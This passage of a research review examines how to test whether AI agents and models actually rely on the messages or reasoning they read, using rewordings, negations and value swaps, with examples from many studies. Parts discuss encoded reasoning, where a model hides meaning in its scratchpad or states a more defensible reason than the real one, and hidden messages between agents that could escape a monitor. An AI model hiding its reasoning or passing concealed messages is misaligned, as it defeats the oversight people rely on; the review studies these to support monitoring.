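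Another commenter worried that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as its successor and preserved it. Roger thought this very unlikely but wanted to see other paraphrasers tried. A harder problem is hidden meaning that doesn't depend on the wording. A model might reach a conclusion for one reason but write down a more defensible one, and a good paraphrase would keep the false reason. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model for which "good" secretly means "bad", though it says a model would be unlikely to stumble on such a sophisticated code. It also points out that occasional rewording is not enough, because a model could do several steps in code and then state the result plainly, and the paraphrase would keep that result.

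Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test for encoded reasoning. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, retraining on original and on paraphrased scratchpads gave nearly the same accuracy on mathematical problems (0.864 to 0.866), while retraining on empty scratchpads gave 0.163. The test again uses Roger's design, with the scratchpads edited before training. It is less clear how current models respond to rewording without such training. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* cites evidence that rewording can moderately reduce performance, for instance by removing hedges.

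Roger's method tests whether a model can learn to do equally well from reworded text. Because training changes the model, the method cannot show whether the original model would have made the same decision after reading that text. Editing a message normally leaves the receiving model unchanged, so it tests this directly, but it cannot avoid the distraction problem that led Roger to use training.

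### Edits that imply a known new answer

An experimenter who inserts a mistake often can't tell what the new answer should be, and so can't check the directional condition. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one new answer.

One task is marking chemistry answers. The model fills in a checklist of true-or-false items, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one example, Qwen3-8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the experimenters switched one item to false without changing the student's answer, the model gave a 6. The other tasks replace the checklist with answers to sub-questions about a factual claim, a query to run on a table, or a line-by-line record of the variables in a short program.

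Let *m* be the text the model wrote, *y* its answer, and *C*(*m*) the answer that the rule gives for that text. Let *m*\* and *y*\* be the edited text and the answer that follows it. Somov and colleagues compare two scores:

- consistency, the share of cases in which *C*(*m*) = *y*;
- strong faithfulness, the share in which *C*(*m*) = *y* and also *C*(*m*\*) = *y*\*.

The difference between consistency and strong faithfulness is the share of cases in which the model seemed to follow its own text but did not follow the edit. The tests covered 12 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, with sampling turned off and the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models disabled. The average difference was roughly 20 percentage points on three of the tasks and about 7 on the table task. On the program task, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, had a consistency of 74% but a strong faithfulness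 of only 16%. The difference was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B on the chemistry task, where the grade is hard to get without the checklist. Its consistency was 70% and its strong faithfulness was 64%.

A short example shows why the program task gave such results. A function adds 1 to its input, stores the sum as *y*, and returns 2*y*. Called with 3, it sets *y* to 4 and returns 8. If the experimenter changes the record to *y* = 7, the record implies an output of 14. But the code is still in the prompt, so a model that can work through it will answer 8, which is correct for the program but fails the test. A low score on this task therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model reads the record poorly. The code is better evidence than the record, and the more capable Qwen models had less need of the record.

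Models also followed edits that corrupted a correct text more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. This may be partly because repairs apply only to questions where the model's own text was wrong, and those are probably harder.

In a further experiment, eight models each passed the intermediate text to a tool, which applied the rule. The difference between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that models often failed because they had trouble applying the rule, although they think the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the text on the program task. This experiment alone cannot separate these explanations, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and removes the opportunity to answer from the original input.

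Telling a model to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth did not help reliably. Under that instruction, Qwen3-8B's strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry and dropped from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training it to prefer responses that follow the edit raised the chemistry score to 73%, but the fact-checking score was 29%.

### Inverting a step and rerunning the agent

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the logic of the first step in a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent regenerate everything after it. In this report's terms, that is a rerun, whereas *Breaking the Chain* replays a single decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the similarity of the new and old answers from 0 to 1. A case counted as a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same after a substantial edit.

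Violations occurred in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. It is unclear how much data these figures are based on. The described set-up has 500 queries, but the overall rate of 77% comes from 30 audited traces. The rates for the separate subjects cannot all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 cases and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23, which makes 35 in total. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the contrast between factual and mathematical questions is large and agrees with the older finding that answers to algebra questions depend on written reasoning far more than answers to school science questions do.

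Khanzadeh concludes that reasoning about factual questions is largely theatre, but the agent's behaviour allows another reading. In later steps, it often identified the contradiction introduced by the edit and returned to its original view, which it could not have done without reading the edited step. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause global warming, and the final answer still scored 0.97 for similarity to the original. The unchanged answer shows that the edited step did not determine the answer, but it does not show that the agent ignored the step. Asking for the answer straight after the edit, before the agent could recover, would have helped to distinguish a step that was ignored from one that was read and corrected.

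### From reasoning to messages

A chain of thought is comparable to a message between agents because both stand between an input and an action. A question leads to a chain of thought and then to an answer, and in the server example, a ticket leads to the planner's message and then to a deployment. The input may also affect the action directly, because the model can still see the question and the executor may be able to see the ticket. Editing the text while holding the input fixed therefore tests the same causal link in both cases, from text to action. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) is an intermediate case. It replaces a block of private reasoning and tests for indirect influence on a separate stream.

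The comparison is looser when the sender and receiver have different evidence. Without tools, a chain of thought draws only on the question and what the model already knows, so a strong enough model can do without it. But a planner may have read a ticket that the executor has never seen, and then even the most capable executor needs the message. Weak dependence in reasoning tests is therefore a poor guide to how much receivers depend on messages. Conversely, an executor that has seen a tool result showing that the live server is locked should override a message that says to use it. By the standards of reasoning research, this would count as unfaithful, but a supervisor would probably approve. An experimenter can find out which situation applies by repeating the edit with the ticket removed from the executor's prompt.

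A receiver also did not write the text it reads, so message tests avoid a possible problem with chain-of-thought tests, in which a model could notice foreign words in its own reasoning and react to the tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, suggest that this advantage is small. They warned four open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking) that their reasoning might have been altered, and altered half of the samples. The models usually detected changes only a little better than by guessing, often even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. The main exception was an irrelevant inserted sentence. When told that there was one, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. Napa and colleagues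 could not test closed frontier models, which may be better at detecting changes.

Where the text appears may matter more than who wrote it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places hints inside the model's reasoning, so that the model continues from them as if they were its own thoughts. If the hints were in the prompt, the model might recognise them as instructions from the user. Messages between agents do arrive in the prompt, so a receiver can treat one as an order to obey or as a claim to check, and we can't tell which it will do from experiments that insert text into reasoning.

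The receiver may also distrust the source named in the message's label. Suppose the experimenter negates the planner's instruction to use the test server, and the executor still deploys there. The executor may have missed the negation, or it may have understood it and decided that the planner was wrong or compromised. The experimenter can check by asking the executor, in a separate replay, what the message requests. If it answers "the live server", it can understand the edited message, and the unchanged deployment probably reflects distrust, habit or other evidence.

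Finally, the sender and receiver may be different models. If a model develops a code while learning to read its own reasoning, that code depends on the same network writing and reading it, and another network may be unable to use it. Two copies of one model are closer to a single model reading its own chain of thought, so a paraphrase test on such a pair could find effects of wording that disappear when a different model receives the same message.

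## Rewording: edits that should leave the action unchanged

A meaning-preserving edit rewords a message but keeps its stated content, to test whether the receiver acts the same way when only the wording changes. These edits range from swapping a single word to discarding almost all of the original text.

### From synonyms to bare facts

The planner's original message is "Deploy the update to the test server, not the live one." Five kinds of rewording might turn it into these:

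| Edit | The message afterwards |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Install the update on the test server, not the live one." |
| Reordered clauses | "Not on the live server but on the test server: deploy the update there." |
| Full paraphrase by another model | "Please put the new version on the machine we keep for trials and leave the one customers use as it is." |
| Translation into German and back | "Apply the update to the test server, not to the active server." |
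| Reduction to a list of facts | "Forbidden target: live server. Action: deploy. Item: the update. Target: test server." |

Synonyms for verbs are fairly safe, but synonyms for the names of things are not. Many companies have a "staging server" as well as a test server, so replacing one name with the other could send the executor to a third machine. Even a correct synonym for a name can cause trouble. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests 29 ways of rewording users' instructions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Success rates for the models, which had at most 24 billion parameters, fell by 21–52% relative to each model's score on the original instructions. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the simulation's fixed phrasing coped well with "grasp a book and put it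 in the sidetable", did worse with hints such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book", and did worst when "novel" replaced "book".

Reordering tests whether the receiver follows a rule about position, such as using the first server named. A full paraphrase changes both the vocabulary and the sentence structure. The paraphrasing model should not be the receiver, and it should not see the ticket, because it may add information from it. Translating the message into another language and back has a similar effect, because the translator has to rebuild the sentence, but the meaning of words can shift. In the table, "live" has become "active", which could describe either server if both are running.

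Rewriting a message as a list of facts also removes tone and emphasis, but the facts still have an order. If the list began with the target, "test" would still be the first server name. The experimenter must also decide what counts as a fact. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) proposes that agents share only actions, the established state of the task and reusable results, and keep their deliberation private. A list made on that principle might omit the planner's reason for avoiding the live server, and the executor would need that reason if circumstances changed.

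A list also repeats errors from the text it is extracted from. In *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), agents passed evidence to one another in different forms. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points when they passed a model's paraphrase of the original evidence, but by 23 to 58 points when they passed claims extracted from the agents' own messages. The extractor was not given the original evidence, so it kept the senders' inferences, and many of those senders supported a wrong answer. The result is a warning about the source of the facts and provides little evidence about lists as a format.

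### Checking that the meaning survived

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An order is neither true nor false, so the experimenter first turns it into a statement, such as "The update must go on the test server and not on the live one." The rewording has added nothing if the original entails it, and has lost nothing if it entails the original. The experimenter needs to check both directions because a rewording such as "The update must go on the test server" follows from the original but would permit the executor to deploy to both servers.

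*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) automates this check with an entailment classifier and keeps a rewording only if it scores above 0.75 in both directions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini also judge the rewordings, which a different model writes. Strict entailment would reject the full paraphrase in the table above, because leaving the live server "as it is" also rules out restarting it. That difference is harmless when the executor is only choosing where to deploy, but it is better to lose a usable rewording than to accept one that changes the instruction.

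Another check is to list in advance the facts a reader must be able to recover (what to deploy, where, and where not), then question someone who has seen only the reworded message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The models are old and some of the styles were humorous, but small losses will add up in any such chain. Every rewording should therefore start from the original message, not from an earlier rewording.

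People can catch errors that both checks miss, if they know what to look for. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) has reviewers reject a paraphrase that adds, removes or changes a key entity, relation or condition. Kim and colleagues gave three reviewers 328 of their reworded instructions, along with a list of the objects in the simulation. A majority accepted 324, but a closer look at the 39 rewordings on which the reviewers had disagreed reduced the number of sound ones to 319, or 97.3%. All the failures came from substituted words, such as "tine" for a fork and "cackleberry" for an egg. Reviewers of the planner's message would likewise need a list of the company's servers.

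Failure rates differ too much between studies for an experimenter to assume that a paraphraser works. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 found only five changes of meaning in 2,400 edited test items, and its verdicts agreed with human ones 94% of the time. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 accepted 98% of paraphrased reasoning in science but 92% in logic. The share of valid paraphrases in *Say It Another Way* (2025) ranged from 33% to 92%, depending on the type of paraphrase and the model that wrote it, though reviewers also rejected unrealistic text.

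If 5% of the rewordings change the meaning, they could account for a flip rate of 5% by themselves. One way to check is to filter the rewordings more strictly and see whether the flip rate falls. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this by keeping only the paraphrases that several model judges all accepted. Models still gave inconsistent answers, so paraphrases that changed the meaning were probably not the main cause.

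### Why one rewording is not enough

*Read and Ignore* (2026) describes a scenario in which a Qwen model said that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs. One rewording of its prompt lowered this figure to 0% and another raised it to 100%, although both were supposed to keep the original meaning. An experimenter who tried only one of these rewordings would report a large fall or a large rise. One who averaged the two would get 50% and might conclude that wording hardly mattered. Results therefore need to be reported separately for each rewording.

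Several rewordings are also more likely to expose a weakness that only some of them trigger. Suppose the executor changes its choice after one in five of all possible rewordings. A single rewording picked at random misses the problem 80% of the time, while ten independent ones all miss it with probability

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11.

Ten paraphrases that one model writes from one prompt may share features, such as opening with "Please" or keeping the servers in the same order, so they are not independent. It is safer to combine paraphrases from different models with a version translated into another language and back, and one written by a person.

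### When the action changes anyway

Suppose the executor picks the test server in 97 of 100 runs after the original message, but in only 60 of 100 after a rewording. There are three possible explanations for this drop, and each calls for a different follow-up.

The rewording may have dropped or blurred a fact the executor needed. To test this, the experimenter adds the fact back in new words without changing the rest of the paraphrase. If the paraphrase said only "Put the new version on the trial machine", the addition might be "The customers' machine must not get it." If the figure then returned to about 97, that would suggest the missing prohibition had caused the change. Restoring the planner's exact phrase would be a poor test because it would bring back the old wording along with the fact.

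A rewording may change the action because the executor is unstable and many harmless changes disturb it. If so, different rewordings should have different effects, and rewording an irrelevant sentence elsewhere in the prompt should also change its choice. Paraphrases can therefore serve as a baseline for other edits. An executor may also correctly state what a message requests when asked, yet fail to act on it. The 7-billion-parameter models that Kim and colleagues trained matched a synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time, but typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used synonyms.

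The trained agents picked up a visible target at over 90% of opportunities when the instruction used its original name, but at only 20–56% when it used a synonym. Some hesitation is sensible, because an agent told to fetch a "novel" may see a "book" and not know whether there is a novel in a drawer it hasn't opened. Kim and colleagues then added software that replaced the synonym with the closest label the agent had seen, once a better match seemed unlikely. Success on the synonym tasks rose by between 17.5 and 49.1 points without any retraining, so the name caused much of the failure.

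Sensitivity to rewording may also lie in software between the message and the model. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests a program that matches requests to steps in a task. When another model reworded the requests, the program sometimes picked the wrong step and marked it as already done or blocked. The agent followed the program's verdict and skipped work it still had to do. The agent interpreted the same reworded requests correctly when it received them without the verdict.

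If a rewording changes the executor's action, the executor may have been relying on an unstated cue in the original wording. Suppose the planner writes "Deploy" when it has checked the ticket and "Put" when it has not, and the executor has learned to check the ticket itself after "Put". Every rewording without "Deploy" should then shift the executor's choice in the same direction, and restoring that word in an otherwise reworded message should restore the original choice.

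An executor that simply obeys any message containing "Deploy" would pass the same test. The planner's logs can separate the two cases. If its choice of verb predicts whether it checked the ticket, the word carries information, and otherwise it is only a trigger. (Some cues may depend on meanings that only the two agents share, and these need tests of their own.)

### AgentDiff: five edits to a user's question

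The largest comparison of different kinds of rewording, *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026), edits the question a user gives an agent rather than a message between agents. It uses five edits. Two change the words, by paraphrasing the whole question or by replacing two or three common verbs or adjectives with synonyms. The other three change the presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text as bullets or separate lines, or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo call the first two "meaning-bearing rewrites", a confusing name because all five edits should preserve the meaning and the correct answer.

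For each edit they calculate an inconsistency rate (IR), the share of edited questions for which the agent's final answer differs from its answer to the original. This is a flip rate. Their main measure is the gap between the two groups:

Δ = ½(IR<sub>paraphrase</sub> + IR<sub>synonym</sub>) − ⅓(IR<sub>reorder</sub> + IR<sub>format</sub> + IR<sub>distractor</sub>).

A positive gap means that changing the words altered more answers than changing the presentation. The tests covered ten models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on two sets of mathematical problems and one set of questions that require several documents. There were 68 combinations, including two styles of prompting and some repeats with other paraphrasers, and about 11,150 edited questions. The average gap was 18.90 percentage points. Paraphrasing alters far more of the text than reformatting does, so Zhang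 and Guo also compared edits of similar size. The gap was then 19.69 points, and it was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations. Without the Qwen models, it was 11.10 points.

Some of the gap may come from lost facts. The small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether they were equivalent to the originals. Fixed rules produced the presentation edits, and a further check ensured that every number, unit and question word survived. The paraphrases therefore had more opportunities to damage a question. When a model from another family, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reviewed 1,486 of the 7B judge's decisions, agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Under MiMo's verdicts, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

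The choice of paraphraser also affected the results. Across eight combinations, the gaps found with the 3B paraphraser correlated well with those from a 14B Qwen model (0.79) but weakly with those from MiMo (0.34).

The gap was also much smaller on Qwen2.5-14B, a model that Zhang and Guo had held back for a final test. They had predicted that the gap would appear when capable models worked on manageable tasks. It averaged 13.0 points across the original combinations of model and task that fit this description, but only 1.08 points across the four with Qwen2.5-14B. The results therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

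Zhang and Guo also compared the agents' steps before and after each edit. For Qwen2.5-14B, changing the words left the first action stable. But from the second step on, the agent's written thoughts resembled the originals less than after a presentation edit, by 5.6 points at step two and 9.3 at step three. The run of altered steps was also 0.17 steps longer on average. If executors behave similarly, a replay that stops at the first action could miss an effect of wording that a rerun would reveal.

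The numbers may not transfer to messages. A math problem contains nearly everything the agent needs, so an agent given a faulty paraphrase has little other information to use. An executor usually also has its own instructions and tool results, which may compensate for a badly reworded message.

### Paraphrasing a software team's messages

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reworded messages between agents in ChatDev, a framework in which agents play roles in a software company and write programs together. The agents attempted five programs ten times each, with their messages left unchanged, paraphrased without context, or paraphrased with context.

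| Program | Passes, original messages | Passes, paraphrased without context | Passes, paraphrased with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze generator | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Painter | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2048 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Word expansion | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Poker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 50 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

Outright failures rose from 16 with the original messages to 30 with paraphrasing without context and 33 with paraphrasing with context. The painting program accounts for about half of the lost passes. Without it, the totals are 8, 4 and 2 passes out of 40, small enough for chance to matter. The poker game never passed, but seven of its ten attempts partly succeeded with the original messages, and all ten failed under either kind of paraphrasing.

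These results show that paraphrasing harmed the team's work, but not whether it removed content or disturbed agents that depended on particular wording. The two are hard to distinguish in programming. If one agent calls a function `draw_board` and a paraphrase changes this to `render_grid`, the new name means the same to a human reader, but the program will crash. The exact name is therefore part of the content, even though it looks like wording. A paraphrase might also keep every requirement but use an unfamiliar layout that the receiving agent, or software that extracts code from its messages, fails to recognise. The table would count both problems as failed programs.

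The paraphraser with context did no better, but it may still have lost content, since a model given the context can still alter a name. Small errors would also accumulate, because the experiment paraphrased messages throughout each run. If each paraphrase had a 95% chance of keeping everything the next agent needed, a chain of 20 messages would have no such losses only 36% of the time.

A further experiment could leave code, file names and numbers untouched and paraphrase only the prose around them. If the programs then worked again, the earlier failures probably came from changing those exact strings. If they still failed, the experimenter could replay single decisions with one paraphrased message at a time, check whether each paraphrase had dropped any requirements, and restore those in new words.

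## Negation and substitution: edits that should change the action

An executor that ignores every message will pass every paraphrase test. To find out whether an executor follows the planner, an experimenter also needs edits that change the message's meaning and as little else as possible. Before running the test, the experimenter should write down the action that each edited message calls for, because afterwards it is easy to read almost any change as the right one.

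The original message is again "Deploy the update to the test server, not the live one."

| Edit | The message afterwards | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Do not deploy the update to the test server." | The live server, or waiting and asking |
| Value swap | "Deploy the update to the live server, not the test one." | The live server |
| Weakened obligation | "I'd lean towards the test server for the update, but either is fine." | Either server, with the test server less certain than before |
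| Message for another case | "Deploy the new logo to the live server, not the test one." | Nothing about this update, so the same choice as with no message |

Only the value swap points to a single action. For the negation, the directional condition has to cover a set of actions. If *A*′ is the set that fits the new message, the executor passes when

π(*A*′ | *h*, *m*′) − π(*A*′ | *h*, *m*) > ε.

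Suppose the executor picks the test server 97 times in 100 after the original message and the live server the other 3 times. After the negation, it uses the live server 45 times, stops to ask 50 times and uses the test server 5 times. Using the live server and stopping to ask both count as *A*′, so the probability of *A*′ rises from 0.03 to 0.95. An experimenter who counted only live deployments would record a rise of 0.42 and miss the 50 runs in which the executor correctly stopped to ask.

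If an edit weakens an order to a suggestion, the executor should use the test server no more often than it did after the order, but more often than it would after a prohibition. This comparison is informative only if the executor has some reason to prefer the live server, such as a deadline. Without one, it may choose the test server every time even if it fully understands the suggestion.

### What a negation leaves open

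The instruction "Do not deploy the update to the test server" rules out one destination without naming another, so the executor could reasonably use the live server or not deploy at all. Adding "use the live one" removes the ambiguity, but it also gives the executor a positive order that it can follow without having read the "not". The short version is therefore a better test of whether the executor processes negation, while the long version better tests whether it follows the message.

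Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, point out that "they should" and "they should not" are contraries, so both can be false. This happens when an action is optional. The strict denial of the planner's order is therefore "You need not use the test server", which is a weakened obligation. An experimenter who asks another model to "negate the message" could get either that or "Do not use the test server", and the two call for different behaviour.

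### How well models handle "not"

Language models have long had trouble with negation, and recent ones still do. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then asked them again with a negation added. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been confident of it originally. If the same holds for instructions, an executor with a strong habit of using the test server would be especially likely to miss a "not" in an instruction about that server.

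These rates may well overstate the problem for messages between agents. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might take the "not" for a mistake. It has less reason to do so with "Do not deploy", which is an ordinary instruction.

Elkins and Chun used more natural sentences. They put 14 ethical dilemmas to 16 models, once as "They should" do something and once as "They should not". Four small open-weight models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, rejected 76% of the positive proposals and 77% of the negated ones, so on average they responded almost identically to opposite proposals. A model that ignored the word "not" would do this, but so would a model that rejected every proposal. The forced choice between agreeing and disagreeing also hid many hedges and refusals, and human coders found that it overcounted endorsement by 38%. Commercial models were mostly steadier,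 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the version without reasoning. Elkins and Chun did not test whether models obey instructions.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of an exact length, wording the instruction in several equivalent ways. The models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". But they complied 50.1% of the time with "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", which also contains a negation.

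Length and word order explain part of this. On nine of the models, the plain instruction scored 54.9% and the "avoid" version 33.8%. A positive sentence with the number near the end scored 36.7%. Negating a message usually lengthens it and moves its key words, so the executor's behaviour may change because of either of these rather than the negation itself. A fair comparison for a negated instruction is a positive one of about the same length, with the server's name in the same place.

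The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on identical content differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". So it is worth negating the planner's message in more than one way, for instance with "The test server is off limits for this update."

### Why a failed negation test is ambiguous

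Suppose the executor still deploys to the test server after receiving the message "Do not deploy the update to the test server." It may be ignoring the planner, or it may have read the message and got the instruction backwards. The difference should matter to a supervisor because clearer writing can fix only the second problem.

Research on model internals supports the second explanation in at least some cases. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong ending. The models scored the right ending higher only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with more than 91% for sentences without the negation. Adding the negation did shift the scores towards the right ending in over 95% of pairs, but often not far enough.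 Part of the cause was attention in the later layers, which favoured words commonly associated with the topic (such as "bird" after "fly"). When Zhou and colleagues restricted that attention, accuracy on the negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

Yoon and colleagues similarly found that negation affected processing inside Gemma 3-12B even when the model failed to handle it correctly. One attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words, normally helps retrieve the original answer. Its attention to the relevant words dropped from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, and from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

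It is useful for an edit test to look at probabilities as well as choices, because an edit can change the probabilities without changing the choice. If the executor's probabilities are 0.97 for the test server and 0.03 for the live one, the margin in favour of the live server is log(0.03/0.97), or about −3.5. If the negation changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, the margin becomes −0.4. The executor's most likely choice is still the test server, but a shift of about 3 makes it unlikely that the executor is insensitive to the negation.

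An experimenter without access to the probabilities can compare the negation with a value swap. If the executor changes its action correctly after the swap but not after the negation, it is responding to the message and probably misreading the "not".

### Swapping one value

A value swap avoids most of these difficulties. The message keeps its length and structure, contains no new logical word, and calls for one specific action, as did Somov and colleagues' edits to written reasoning. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a strict check in which a model accepts a swap only if it replaces one local value and leaves the rest of the text intact. The check rejects replacements that add something, such as "48 of her closest friends" for "48", and limits how far the length may change. The planner's message names both servers, so both names must be swapped. Changing only the first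 would give "Deploy the update to the live server, not the live one." The swap also needs a reordered version beside it, to rule out an executor that simply picks whichever server is named first.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested direction on ordinary text messages. One agent answered a question and explained its reasoning. A second agent read this message and the passages it needed to answer the question itself. Another model then rewrote the message to reach a wrong answer if the original was right, or the right answer if it was wrong.

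On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, the receiver GPT-4o-mini scored 96.0% with correct messages, 90.8% with no message, and 57.0% after the rewriting made the correct messages wrong. Correcting wrong messages raised its score from 37.0% to 66.7%. Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and question set.

A fall in accuracy shows that the receiver abandoned the right answer, but not which answer it gave instead. Gong and colleagues therefore examined 82 cases in which an unedited wrong message had changed the receiver's answer from correct to incorrect. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the message. The questions were open-ended, so confusion alone would rarely produce such a match. In these 77 cases the receiver passed the directional test, but its answer became wrong as a result.

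The rewritten messages shared only 60–73% of their words with the originals, so the change in wording might have contributed to the result. In a stricter version, Gong and colleagues changed the answer line and at most one other sentence, leaving at least 90% of the text in place. They used questions that the receiver had answered correctly without help. On HotpotQA, the edit turned 9 of 81 correct answers wrong for GPT-4o-mini, 10 of 80 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2 of 83 for Kimi K2.6. On MuSiQue, a similar set of questions, the figures were 12 of 48, 13 of 51 and 3 of 49. On a set of database queries, one of 113 answers changed.

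The stricter edit is cleaner but makes the message less believable. The reasoning still supports the old answer, so a receiver that reads closely has good reason to distrust the new one. Short orders like the planner's do not have this problem, but if the planner had added "because the live server is locked", the experimenter would have to change the reason too.

In *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), an executor had to look something up before it could act safely. Only the message told it where to look, and it had nothing to check the message against. Across four models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the executor completed the task safely in 88.7% of runs with the right directions, in 14.6% with no message, and in 1 of 240 with the wrong directions. If the executors had ignored the wrong directions, their safe completion rate should have been about 14.6%, so they were very probably following them.

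### A fact-swap between diffusion agents

The clearest directional result comes from agents that did not exchange text. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* uses diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. The sender's message was four vectors of 128 numbers each. The experimenters could not change "test" to "live" by hand in these vectors, so they changed a fact in the sender's private context and let the sender produce a new message.

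The main test used a small model called Tiny-A2D, and each question required following a chain of two to four facts split between the two agents. After the swap, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases and chose the substituted target in 72.9%. It therefore switched to some other answer in at least 16.5% of cases, which a plain flip rate would have counted as successes. The receiver's accuracy with unaltered messages was also 72.9%, so it followed swapped facts as well as original ones. With no message, its accuracy was 8.6%.

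The larger Dream-7B did the same on a different task. One agent knew which of ten slots it needed a code for, and the other held the table of codes. When the experimenters changed an entry in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time.

Two features of the design made success likely. The receiver had no other source for the missing fact, so nothing contradicted the message. The experimenters had also trained a small adapter to carry these messages, and on Tiny-A2D the training partly contrasted right messages with wrong ones. The results show that a receiver can follow the content of a message it has learned to read. They are weak evidence about how an executor without such training treats a planner's sentence when it also has a ticket, a history and its own default behaviors.

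### Weakened obligations

Agents often soften one another's instructions, usually by summarising them. Whether this matters depends partly on how differently the receiver acts on "must" and "may".

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, measured this with a rule in the agent's instructions rather than in a message. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and were told to keep costs down. A regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, but these suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions stated that large purchases now required certified suppliers, without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions stated only that the state had enacted a regulation, Qwen 3.5 Flash still complied in 100% of trials, but compliance fell from 100% to 40% for Gemini 3 Flash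 and to 32% for Gemma 4 31B.

Qwen may have noticed the weaker wording and complied anyway, since a weaker rule still permits compliance and a cautious agent may choose it. The drops are also hard to interpret, because the neutral sentence, "The state has enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", does not mention certificates and so removes information along with the obligation. A closer edit would keep the sentence about certified suppliers and change only "requires" to "recommends".

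### A restriction that weakened in handoffs

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a restriction loses its force when one agent hands work to another in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Their tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each had an unresolved obstacle, typically a missing approval, and the experimenters specified in advance which actions it ruled out.

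In each of the 1,296 runs, a reviewer with the full record correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action after reading the handoff, the goal and some notes, but not the full policy. The approval was still missing at the end, so any change in what the executor believed it could do came from the handoff.

In the control runs, the handoff restated the restriction directly. In the others, the writer worked under conditions that tend to soften a message:

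- compression, in which it shortened the record, sometimes over several simulated steps;
- an existing plan or deadline, placed ahead of the restriction;
- convergence, in which earlier notes repeated that everyone agreed or that the risk was low;
- deferral, which left the unresolved approval to somebody later in the chain;
- precedent, in which a similar past case stood in for current permission.

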